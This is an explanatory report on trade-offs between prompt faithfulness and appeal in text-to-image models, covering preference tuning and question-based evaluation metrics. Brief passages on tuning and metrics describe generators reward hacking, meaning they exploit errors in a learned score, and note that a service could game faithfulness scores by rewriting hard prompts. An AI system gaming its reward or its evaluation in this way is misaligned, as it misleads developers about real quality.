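# Prompt faithfulness and aesthetic appeal as competing standards for generated images

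## What an image generator is asked to do, and how it is tuned

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's GPT-Image series and Google's Nano Banana. Developers keep improving these models after their initial training, which can mean, among other things, making the pictures match their prompts more exactly or making them look better.

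Which of two generated images is better can depend on whether they are judged by faithfulness to the prompt or by aesthetic appeal. Suppose a model returns two images for the prompt "two blue cups to the left of a red book". The first is flat and badly lit, but it matches the prompt. The second has soft morning light and a pleasing composition, but it shows only one cup. Someone making a counting worksheet for children needs the first, while someone who wants a picture for a café wall may well choose the second and never notice the missing cup.

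People judge generated images by three standards. Prompt faithfulness is how fully an image shows what its prompt states. (Many papers call this "alignment", which is confusing because the word also refers to training on human preferences.) Aesthetic appeal is how good the image looks to viewers, whether or not it matches the prompt. Overall preference is which of two images for the same prompt a person picks when given no criterion. If a plain image shows everything in the prompt and a beautiful one leaves out a cup, the plain image wins on faithfulness and the beautiful one on appeal, while overall preference depends on who is looking and how much the missing cup bothers them. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) notes that a score trained on overall preferences combines aesthetics, realism and prompt match in one number.

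Real systems divide in much the same way. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more than twenty models on 801 prompts with hard, checkable demands, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code for a web page, met every demand in 40.5% of the prompts scored, against 14.9% for the dedicated image model GPT-Image-2.5. But GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated GPT-Image-2.5 higher on looks, at 5.51 out of 10 against 4.61 for GPT-6 Astra. The prompts favour systems that reason well, so these results may not carry over to easy requests.

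Hu and colleagues also compared their benchmark scores with rankings from public arenas, websites where users choose between two images. These arenas measure overall preference in the sense above. The scores and rankings correlate strongly. Nano Banana Pro is an exception, since it leads the dedicated image models on the benchmark but ranks only in the middle of the arenas.

### Counting, spatial relations and attribute binding

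The cups prompt contains the three demands that models most often get wrong. Counting means drawing the stated number of an object, here two cups. A spatial relation is the stated position of one object relative to another, here left of the book. Attribute binding means giving each property to the right object, here blue to the cups and red to the book. Binding errors come in two forms, which Ghosh and colleagues call swapping and leakage. In swapping, the cups come out red and the book blue. In leakage, the colour appears on something in the background, such as a blue tablecloth.

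Progress on all three has been large but uneven. In 2023, the best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested got 15% of images right on position and 35% on binding, with prompts that named only two objects. That test is now nearly saturated. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge newer models on the same prompts and found Gemini 2.5 Flash Image correct on 96.7%. The annotators answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, which helped them keep the two judgements apart.

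The replacement test has longer prompts, of three to ten "atoms", where an atom is an object, a relation, or an attribute such as a colour or a count. The strongest model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Much of that drop occurs because a prompt counts as right only if every atom in it is right. If errors were independent, a success rate of 85.3% per atom would give about 62% on three-atom prompts, 20% on ten-atom prompts and 38% averaged over the whole test. Accuracy also varied by type of atom, with Qwen-Image drawing the right objects 99% of the time but getting their relative positions right 60% of the time.

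Counting gets worse as the number rises. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, asked nine systems for anything from 1 to 100 objects and scored how close each count came, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single kind of object, the open model FLUX.2 dev scored 0.56 on requests up to 25 and 0.08 on requests above 75. None of the five commercial systems passed 0.16 in that top range. (Some of the commercial images date from early 2025, and human counters disagree a good deal about pictures that crowded.)

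Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a simple mechanism for missing objects. Suppose an image has room for M distinguishable objects and the model puts n objects into those places at random. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one, so the expected number missing is roughly n(n − 1)/2M. With 100 places, a request for five objects loses a tenth of an object on average, and a request for twenty loses nearly two. The formula cannot account for images with too many objects, so it is at most a partial explanation.

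### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn to undo noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set out the flow version. During training, the developer takes a picture x₀ and some random noise x₁ and blends them:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

Here t runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The model receives the blend, the value of t and the picture's caption, which a text encoder has turned into numbers. It predicts the direction from picture to noise, x₁ − x₀, and the training loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make an image, the model starts from fresh noise and takes small steps against the predicted direction, with the prompt as an input at every step, until a clean picture remains. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default. A diffusion model differs mainly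 in how it blends picture and noise, and it usually predicts the noise itself.

This training guarantees neither faithfulness nor appeal. The squared error has no term for the number of cups or for beauty, so anything the model learns about either has to come from the data. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe raw web captions as short and noisy. The captions they describe contain a lot of search-engine text and seldom say what objects look like or where they are. A photograph of two blue cups might be captioned "our new breakfast range", and a model can't learn the meaning of "two" from that caption. The data doesn't ensure appeal either, because a model that reproduces the mix of pictures on the web will reproduce the dull ones too.

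Developers respond by filtering out poor pictures and having another model write detailed captions. They then fine-tune on a small, carefully chosen set of examples. These steps help, but fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples. Wu and colleagues describe a plateau where adding examples barely improves either the images' appearance or their faithfulness to the prompt. They compared ten technical reports on leading models from April 2025 to April 2026, and all of the models went through a further stage, preference tuning.

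### Preference tuning

Preference tuning is further training of a finished generator towards images that people or a reward model rate higher. A reward model takes an image, usually together with its prompt, and returns a score. The procedure has three steps:

1. The generator draws several images for one prompt.
2. People or a reward model score the images, or say which of two is better.
3. An update to the generator's weights makes images like the better ones more likely and images like the worse ones less likely.

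For the cups prompt, the same tuning procedure pushes the generator towards the plain image if it rewards the correct count and towards the other image if it rewards beauty.

Most methods try, directly or indirectly, to maximise one quantity:

expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ original model)

The expected reward is the average score of the images that the tuned model generates. The rest is the KL penalty, named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's output has moved from the original's. Each image that the tuned model generates has a ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when nothing has changed and large when the tuned model often generates images that the original almost never generated. The number β sets how heavily the divergence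 is penalized.

*Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution. The ideal tuned model produces each image with its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model produces the one-cup image nine times for every correct image, and the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for the one-cup image. With β = 1, the odds against a correct image fall from 9:1 to about 3.3:1. With β = 0.25, the odds become about 6:1 in its favour.

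Developers add the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want. It may cover a single standard, and it will have errors. A generator tuned hard enough on the reward produces images that exploit those errors and score well without being any better, which is known as reward hacking. The original model already has some competence at things the reward leaves out, such as lighting, anatomy and variety, and keeping the tuned model close to it is a crude way to preserve that competence. Liu and colleagues found that tuning without the penalty reduced image quality under some rewards and variety under another. But the penalty also discourages good changes, so a high β may protect appeal partly by limiting gains in faithfulness.

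**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** learns from pairs. Its data are prompts, each with a preferred image and a rejected one. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one image beats another depends on the difference between their rewards. The exact solution above ties an image's reward to the ratio between its tuned and original probabilities, so that ratio can stand in for the reward, and training needs no separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

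−log σ( β log [p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − β log [p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

where p is the tuned model's probability, p₀ the original's, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A diffusion model has no practical way to compute the probability of a finished image. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, describe the usual way round this, which they credit to Wallace and colleagues. The trainer adds noise to both images and measures how accurately the tuned and original models predict it. The loss falls when the tuned model improves on the original by more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Everything that DPO learns about "better" comes from the pairs. If most judges chose the lovely one-cup picture, single cups become more likely.

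**Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** compares the scores of a group of images that the current model has just drawn for one prompt. Each image gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at the cups prompt show two, one, one and three cups. The counting reward that Liu and colleagues used is 1 minus the error as a share of the requested number, so the images score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.22, which gives the correct image an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The update makes the steps that led to the first image more likely and the steps that led to the others less likely. The training objective limits how much a single update can gain from changing these probabilities, and it subtracts the KL penalty. If all four images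 score the same, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from their scores.

GRPO therefore needs variety, but an ordinary flow model provides little because the same starting noise always produces the same picture. Liu and colleagues add randomness at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images unchanged. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training to save computing.

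DPO usually uses a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO usually keeps generating new images as the model changes. The ten technical reports that Wu and colleagues compared largely converge on combining the two, although at least seven variants of GRPO appeared within about a year.

### The Pareto frontier

With two standards, there may be no single best model. Each model can be plotted as a dot, with faithfulness on the horizontal axis and appeal on the vertical axis. A model that draws plain, correct cups is at the lower right, and one that draws beautiful pictures with cups missing is at the upper left. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both standards and better on at least one, so neither of these two dominates the other. Both dominate a model at the lower left, whose pictures are ugly and wrong. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. Moving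 from one model on the frontier to another improves one standard only by worsening the other, so a line through them slopes down from upper left to lower right.

The software library *EvalGIM* (2024) already makes this kind of comparison, with frontiers for prompt match, diversity and realism. The scores from Hu and colleagues give a small real example. The middle columns show the percentage of scored prompts with every demand met and the rating out of 10 for looks.

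| Model | Faithfulness | Appeal | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.5 | 4.61 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.5 | 4.61 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 5.08 | none |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 4.62 | Nano Banana Pro |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 5.51 | none |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 2.99 | all the others |

Three models form the frontier, along which more faithfulness goes with less appeal. Seedream 5.0 Pro lies inside it, so its developers could hope to improve on both standards at once. Tuning can raise both scores, or it can move a model along the frontier, raising one score and lowering the other. The frontier also shows only what developers have built so far. Between Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, Google's scores rose from 5.5 to 23.9 on faithfulness and from 2.99 to 5.08 on appeal.

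## Faithfulness as a list of questions about the prompt

To place a model on the faithfulness axis, developers score how well each image matches its prompt. They usually split the prompt into separate claims and check each one against the image. "Two blue cups to the left of a red book" contains six claims: there are cups, there is a book, the cups number two, the cups are blue, the book is red, and the cups are to the left of the book. Because a benchmark may involve thousands of images, models do the checking instead of people. A language model turns the prompt into questions, and a visual question answering (VQA) model answers them from the image. The image's faithfulness score is the share of answers that agree with the prompt. These question-based metrics largely replaced CLIPScore, which compares the whole prompt with the whole image in one step.

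### What CLIPScore misses

CLIP is a model with two halves. One turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other does the same for a text. Its training used 400 million images with captions from the web, and it pushed the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used the model to rate captions that people or programs had written for photographs:

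CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text embedding, image embedding), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice it ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1.

CLIPScore did this job well. Hessel and colleagues tested it on FOIL, an existing dataset that pairs true captions with copies in which one noun is wrong, for example "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". The true caption got the higher score 87% of the time. Other researchers then used the score to rate generated images against their prompts. But generated images often have the right objects in the wrong number or colours, and CLIP is poor at detecting those errors.

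Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested attribute binding by giving CLIP synthetic images of two objects, each with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes. CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 50% to 56% of cases, depending on the set of images, where guessing would give 50%. A picture of red cups and a blue book would therefore score about as well on the cups prompt as a correct picture. CLIP is only somewhat better at counting. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), each of 540 photographs came with nine captions that differed only in the number, from "two" to "ten". A standard version of CLIP chose the right number 32% of the time, against 11% for guessing. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) tested various CLIP models and also found them poor with quantities.

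The counting problem comes at least partly from the data. Captions rarely give an exact number above six, because people write "a group of" instead. The nouns alone are also usually enough to match a caption to its image. When training included captions with deliberately wrong numbers, counting accuracy rose from 32% to 76%.

Binding may be harder to repair. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the colour of a particular object from a single embedding. The classifiers were right at least 95% of the time for images and almost always for texts, so each embedding contains the information, but the comparison between them loses it. A linear transformation of the text embeddings recovered some of it. But Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is CLIP ideal?* that such repairs have a limit. If a space of this kind represents basic image content correctly under cosine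 similarity, it can't also get attribute binding, spatial relations or negation fully right. In their argument, the embedding of an image of two objects has to be close to the embeddings of both objects and far from all others, and the best position is in the direction of their sum. If colours add in the same way, the sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which object, because "blue" + "cup" + "red" + "book" has the same total whichever object is blue. The two papers are compatible, since a transformation can improve the matching without making it perfect.

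### TIFA

Questions avoid this problem because each one concerns only a small part of the prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, built an early and influential metric of this type, which has four stages:

1. **Element extraction.** The language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt, which are its nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and short phrases. It assigns each to one of twelve categories, such as object, colour, counting or spatial relation.
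2. **Two questions per element.** For "two" in the cups prompt, one question would be "Are there two cups?", with the answer "yes". The other would be "How many cups are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.
3. **Filtering.** A text-only question-answering model, UnifiedQA, receives the prompt and the question but no image. It answers once with the choices and once without them. If either answer differs too much from the expected one, the question is dropped, since the prompt probably doesn't settle it.
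4. **Answering.** The VQA model receives the image and the remaining questions and picks an answer to each.

GPT-3 completes the first two stages in a single run, with 15 worked examples as a guide. When people checked 1,000 questions that had passed the filter, they found only seven unreasonable. The score for a text T and an image I with N questions is

faithfulness(T, I) = (1/N) × Σ 1[VQA answer to question i = expected answer to question i]

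where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. An image with nine right answers out of twelve scores 0.75, and the three wrong answers show where it failed. CLIPScore gives no such information.

The TIFA benchmark contains 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about six per prompt. Nearly half of the prompts are captions of real photographs. The others come from earlier collections of test prompts and include things that few photographs show, such as a blue apple.

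To test whether TIFA agreed with human judgement, Hu and colleagues had people rate 800 images from five generators on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared ratings and scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with human ratings was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. TIFA's correlation depended on the VQA model, and was 0.49 with the weakest of the five they tried. Even the best model, mPLUG, agreed with human answers on only 84.5% of the questions.

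### Davidsonian Scene Graph

Some of TIFA's remaining error came from the questions themselves. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, set four requirements for a good list:

- **Atomic.** Each question covers a single fact. "Is there a blue cup?" fails, because "no" could mean that there is no cup or that the cup is green.
- **Complete.** Together the questions cover everything in the prompt, and nothing else.
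- **Unique.** No two questions cover the same fact, since a duplicate gives that fact extra weight.
- **Validly dependent.** A question that presupposes something counts only if the presupposition holds. The colour of the cups is a sensible question only if there are cups.

TIFA's design conflicts with the uniqueness requirement because it generates two questions for every element. About two thirds of its questions are yes/no questions and the rest are multiple choice. If each multiple-choice question repeats a yes/no question, about 67% of the questions are unique.

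Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed the meaning of sentences by breaking them into simple propositions. Before generating questions, DSG turns the prompt into tuples, which are short ordered lists. An entity is a tuple with one member, such as (cups) or (book). An attribute has two members, a property and the entity it describes, as in (blue, cups), (two, cups) and (red, book). A relation has three, as in (left of, cups, book). Global features, such as bright lighting, apply to the whole image and have one member.

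In three separate steps, a language model writes the tuples, turns each one into a yes/no question, and lists which tuples depend on which others. Splitting the work leaves room for more than twenty worked examples per step, compared with fewer than ten when the model does everything at once. The result is a dependency graph, with an arrow from each question to the questions that only make sense if its answer is yes.

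Experts then judged the questions for 30 prompts and found that 96.5% of DSG's were atomic, against 78.5% of TIFA's, and 97.5% were unique, against 65.4%. The 65.4% is close to the estimate above, which suggests that the paired questions explain most of the duplication. Thirty prompts is a small sample. GPT-3.5 checked uniqueness on a larger set of 160 prompts and found a narrower gap, 90.5% to 73.4%, but it made mistakes, such as counting "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" as duplicates.

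### Scoring with dependencies

Suppose a generator responds to the cups prompt with an image of a red book and no cups. The VQA model gets five of the six questions right, but wrongly answers that the cups are blue.

| Question | Depends on | VQA answer | Flat score | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there cups? | – | no | 0 | 0 |
| Is there a book? | – | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are there two cups? | cups | no | 0 | 0 |
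| Are the cups blue? | cups | yes (wrong) | 1 | 0 |
| Is the book red? | book | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are the cups to the left of the book? | cups, book | no | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **3/6** | **2/6** |

The flat score gives the image a point for the colour of cups that aren't there. With dependencies, a "no" to the first question means that every question about the cups also counts as a "no", and the score falls to the correct 2/6. Cho and colleagues show a real example of this kind of error, in which a VQA model answered that an image contained no car, and then that the car was playing soccer.

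Another option is to drop the dependent questions instead of counting them as failures. In the example, this leaves only the questions of whether the cups are there, whether the book is there and whether the book is the right colour, so the image scores 2/3. That is higher than its score under either of the other methods, even though the cups are missing.

Cho and colleagues compared all three methods. With a VQA model called PaLI, the correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.570 for the flat score, 0.561 with dependent questions dropped and 0.571 with dependent questions counted as "no", so the choice barely affects how images rank. It has a larger effect on agreement with people on individual questions, which was 65.2% for the flat score, 71.4% when dependent questions were dropped and 73.8% when they were counted as "no". Accounting for dependencies therefore matters most when the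 score is used to find out what is wrong with an image.

Recent papers still use scoring with dependencies. *WeGenBench* (2026) instructs its VQA model to fail every attribute of a missing or unrecognisable object. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses dependency graphs with an average of 18 questions per prompt and turns the resulting score into a training reward.

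However, the prompts have become much harder. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that eleven leading systems scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on DSG's own prompts, which leaves little room to tell them apart. They collected 310 difficult prompts from users of a public arena, averaging about 430 words and 30 questions each. The same systems scored between 0.52 and 0.86 on these prompts. Some chains of dependent questions are five levels deep, so an image can lose many points for one missing object.

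### How far to trust the answers

Dependencies correct a false "yes" about the colour of the cups only if the VQA model correctly answers "no" to "Are there cups?" VQA models tend to answer "yes" too often, so they may get both questions wrong. Because "yes" is almost always the expected answer, such errors raise the score. On DSG's prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored about 80% with PaLI's answers but 59% with people's answers.

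In *What makes a good metric?* (2024), Ross, Hall and colleagues raised this objection to TIFA, DSG and a related metric. When they replaced the VQA model with a language model that received the questions but no image, the scores fell only slightly. They point out that a program that always printed "yes" would also score well. In another test they paired the questions with images chosen at random, and the scores dropped sharply. So the VQA model does respond to the image, at least when the image is completely unrelated to the prompt. But high scores don't show whether it checked the details or guessed the likely answer. As one remedy, Ross and colleagues suggest including questions whose correct answer is "no".

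The answering models have improved since then. Ban and colleagues had an annotator answer 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotator on 93.0% of them, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. PaLI's 73.8% came from different images and questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. High agreement is also easier to reach if most correct answers are "yes".

The model that writes the questions affects the score as well. When Ban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write the questions instead of Gemini 3 Pro, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved by more than one place in the ranking. A score of 0.80 therefore means little without the list of questions behind it, while a comparison of two systems on the same list is more dependable. (Some metrics, including VQAScore and Soft-TIFA, use the VQA model's probabilities in place of its yes-or-no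 answers.)

### Hard cases

Even if every question were answered correctly, some doubt would remain about what faithfulness is. This report has so far defined it as how fully an image shows what its prompt states. That definition works well for prompts about cups and books, but it is less clear for prompts that state little or that state things nobody can check.

A vague prompt, such as "something cheerful for the kitchen", yields perhaps one or two questions, and thousands of very different images would pass. Benchmarks mostly avoid such prompts. Hu and colleagues removed the category "abstract" from one of the collections they drew on for TIFA, and *InfiHall-Bench* (2026) instructs the language model that writes its prompts to use common objects and visually clear constraints. Published scores therefore describe faithfulness to specific requests. Under the definition, nearly every image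 is faithful to a vague prompt because the prompt rules out so little. A user may still reject the image because of a wish the prompt didn't express, and that disappointment shows up in overall preference.

Ambiguity is a different problem, because the prompt does specify something but has more than one reading. "Left of the book" could mean the viewer's left or, if the book's cover faces the viewer, the book's own left. "A cat" could mean exactly one cat or at least one. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) instructs its judging model to use the viewer's perspective and to count "a cat" as exactly one. Such rules make scores consistent, but the user may have meant something else. People also read more into a question than its literal words. Cho and colleagues describe a prompt for a sign with the words "no dogs". The VQA model answered that the sign said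 this, but the human raters answered that it didn't, because they took the question to be whether the sign said *only* that.

Subjective words cause more trouble. Real users ask for images that are "elegant" or "highly detailed", and Cho and colleagues found that people disagree with one another about whether an image qualifies. VQA models are more generous. On questions about style, PaLI answered "yes" for about 80% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images and people for about 15%. There are at least three ways to treat these words:

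- Cho and colleagues suggest leaving out details that nobody can verify by looking.
- *WeGenBench* accepts a claim only if the image contains enough evidence for most people to agree, so a disputed word counts against the image.
- Ban and colleagues label each question as a matter of faithfulness or of aesthetics, and count only the faithfulness questions towards the faithfulness score.

The labels seem to fit best when the aim is to compare faithfulness with appeal. If the prompt asks for "beautiful blue cups", an image can't be fully faithful without also being appealing, so counting "beautiful" towards faithfulness would make the faithfulness score partly a measure of appeal. The drawback of separating the two is that the faithfulness score leaves out something the user asked for.

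Images can also contain details that the prompt didn't ask for. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) classes these extra objects, attributes or relations as hallucinations, separate from failures to follow the prompt. Its example is an image for "a bowl of apples" that also contains oranges. The paper formally defines an object hallucination as any object that the prompt doesn't name, which, taken literally, would include the table under the cups. Every image has to contain things that its prompt leaves out, since no prompt describes every surface and shadow. TIFA's approach is closer to treating the prompt as a summary of the image, which can be accurate without being complete.

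Question-based metrics detect few additions, because a complete list in DSG's sense covers only what the prompt mentions or implies. The judging instructions in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* explicitly allow extra elements unless they contradict the prompt. A spoon beside the two cups is therefore acceptable, but a third cup is an error because the prompt specifies two. The oranges are a borderline case. The phrase "a bowl of apples" doesn't rule out other fruit, but most people would expect only apples in the bowl, so a question writer has to decide whether the prompt implies this.

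The formula also gives every question equal weight. Adding "and a spoon" to the cups prompt creates a seventh question. An image without the spoon then loses one point out of seven, and so does an image with green cups. Many people would consider the missing object the worse error. Hu and colleagues told their human raters that objects matter more than attributes, and that a missing object's attributes count as missing too, but TIFA's formula reflects neither instruction. Dependencies help in some cases, since an image without the cups now loses four points, one each for their existence, number, colour and position. But an image without the spoon still loses only one. An object's weight depends on how much detail the prompt gives about it, which is at best a rough guide to its importance.

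*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) instead has a judging model compare two images on the prompt's "core visible constraints". This lets some constraints count more than others, but which ones count as core depends on the judging model. No set of weights suits everyone. A designer who needs a company's exact shade of blue, for example, might consider the colour more important than the spoon. A list keeps the answer to each question available, so anyone who disagrees with equal weights can apply others.

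Finally, some image services use a language model to expand the user's prompt into a longer description, and the generator receives only that description. Faithfulness can then be measured against either text. Suppose the rewritten cups prompt is "blue ceramic cups beside a red leather book on an oak table, in soft morning light". The generator draws three blue cups to the right of the book and gets everything else right. The image is completely faithful to the rewritten prompt, but it scores 4/6 on the user's because the rewriting dropped "two" and "to the left of". If the rewriting instead keeps all six claims and the generator draws a marble table rather than an oak one, the image scores 6/6 on the user's prompt but misses a detail that the rewriting added.

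A developer can use both scores. The score on the user's prompt measures the whole service and the score on the rewritten prompt measures only the generator, so a gap between them can show that the rewriting is at fault. Only the original prompt matters to the user, who may never see the rewritten one. The judge in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* also receives what its instructions call the original user prompt. A fair comparison between a service that rewrites prompts and one that doesn't must use the original too, because otherwise a service could raise its score by rewriting difficult requests into easy ones.

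## Faithfulness as one probability, and how well the scores track people

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, gave a VQA model the whole prompt as one question rather than a list of questions, and used the probability of a "Yes" answer as the score. In their tests this metric, VQAScore, matched human judgments more often than TIFA or DSG did. A later metric, Soft-TIFA, returns to separate questions but still uses probabilities.

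### One question about the whole prompt

The definition fits on one line:

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

A VQA model writes its answer in small pieces of text, and it computes a probability for every possible piece before writing each one. TIFA and DSG keep only the finished answer, while VQAScore uses the probability of "Yes", which preserves the model's confidence. Suppose this probability is 0.97 for a correct picture of the cups and 0.62 for a picture with one cup missing. Both images would get the written answer "yes" and tie, but the probabilities would rank the correct one higher.

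Using the probability also makes the bias towards "yes" less harmful. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, a popular open VQA model, answered "Yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was "no". If the bias raises the probability by a similar amount for every image, the ranking of the images stays the same. The scores are harder to interpret, since 0.62 doesn't mean the image has a 62% chance of matching the prompt.

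Lin and colleagues base their case against decomposition on prompts such as "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". For this prompt, DSG produced questions like "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". An image of an angry caller beside a happy person in a chair would pass both, because neither question links a mood to what the person is doing. A better question writer could have asked whether the person on the phone is happy, so the example shows a fault in the questions ChatGPT wrote at the time, not necessarily in decomposition itself.

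With a single question, the VQA model has to check the whole prompt at once. Lin and colleagues trained their own model to do this, CLIP-FlanT5, which combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model FlanT5. CLIP-FlanT5 processes the image and the question together, so the question can affect how it represents the image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 processes the image before the question.

They tested the metric on Winoground and EqBen, two benchmarks for matching images with captions. Each item has two images and two captions, and the metric scores all four combinations. The text score is the share of items where the right caption scores higher for both images. The image score is the share where the right image scores higher for both captions, and the group score is the share that meets both conditions. Random scoring would get 25% on text and on images, because each requires two correct results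 with a 50% chance apiece. It would get about 17% on the group score, because both correct pairings outscore both wrong ones in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

| Metric | Winoground: text | image | group | EqBen: text | image | group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIPScore | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| DSG with CLIP-FlanT5 | 16.3 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 17.1 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
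| VQAScore with LLaVA | 45.5 | 41.3 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 35.0 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | – | – | – |

VQAScore is well above chance on both benchmarks, though far below people on Winoground. A metric fails the image test whenever it scores the same image higher for both captions, which may be why CLIPScore falls below chance on Winoground. DSG probably scores below chance because of ties. If both images pass every question, neither wins and the item counts as a failure, so DSG's low score may not mean that it ranks the wrong image higher.

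Matching captions is also a different task from rating generated images. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI-Bench*, collected 1,600 prompts from professional designers and had three people rate each result from 1 to 5 for how well it matched. They then counted how often each metric put two images in the same order as people did, including ties. VQAScore agreed with people on 64.1% of pairs, DSG with the same VQA model on 54.6% and CLIPScore on 50.8%. So VQAScore had a clear lead, but it still disagreed with people on more than a third of pairs. (The two papers share most of their authors.)

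### Picking the best of several images

A good metric can improve results without any training. The user generates several images and keeps the highest-scoring one. *GenAI-Bench* tested this on 800 prompts, with DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL each generating nine images per prompt. The table shows people's average rating of the chosen image.

| Image chosen by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD XL, best of 3 | SD XL, best of 9 |
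|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| CLIPScore | 4.05 | 4.01 | 3.34 | 3.37 |
| DSG | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.34 | 3.39 |
| VQAScore | 4.16 | 4.25 | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| People's own ratings | 4.39 | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.95 |

Choosing among nine images by VQAScore achieved about 40% of the improvement that choosing by people's ratings did. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the bottom row uses the same ratings to choose the image and to grade it, so it benefits from any rating that was too high. For DALL-E 3, most of the gain came from prompts that involve counting, comparison or logic, where the average rating rose from 3.77 to 4.05. On simpler prompts it rose from 4.51 to 4.62, since there was little room to improve.

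*GenAI-Bench* also reports that VQAScore miscounted when an image had many objects, overlooked details that took up little of the picture, and misread ambiguous prompts, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. These errors matter more if a developer trains on the score, because training can lead to reward hacking. Choosing among nine images only returns one that the generator would have drawn anyway.

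### A probability for each item

Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches in Soft-TIFA, which they built for their *GenEval 2* benchmark. Templates generate the prompts in that benchmark, so matching templates can generate the questions too. Each object, attribute, count and relation gets exactly one question, and no language model has the chance to write a bad one or leave one out. For each question, the metric takes the probability that the VQA model gives to the expected answer, such as "four", "white" or "yes". It then averages the N probabilities in one of two ways:

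arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of items that are right. The geometric mean is closer to a judgment of the whole prompt, because a single probability near zero makes it low. In one example, the generator Flux.1-dev received the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The VQA model gave the expected answer a probability of 0.99 on five of the seven questions, but almost zero on the two about the number of bicycles and cows. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, which is about five sevenths, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

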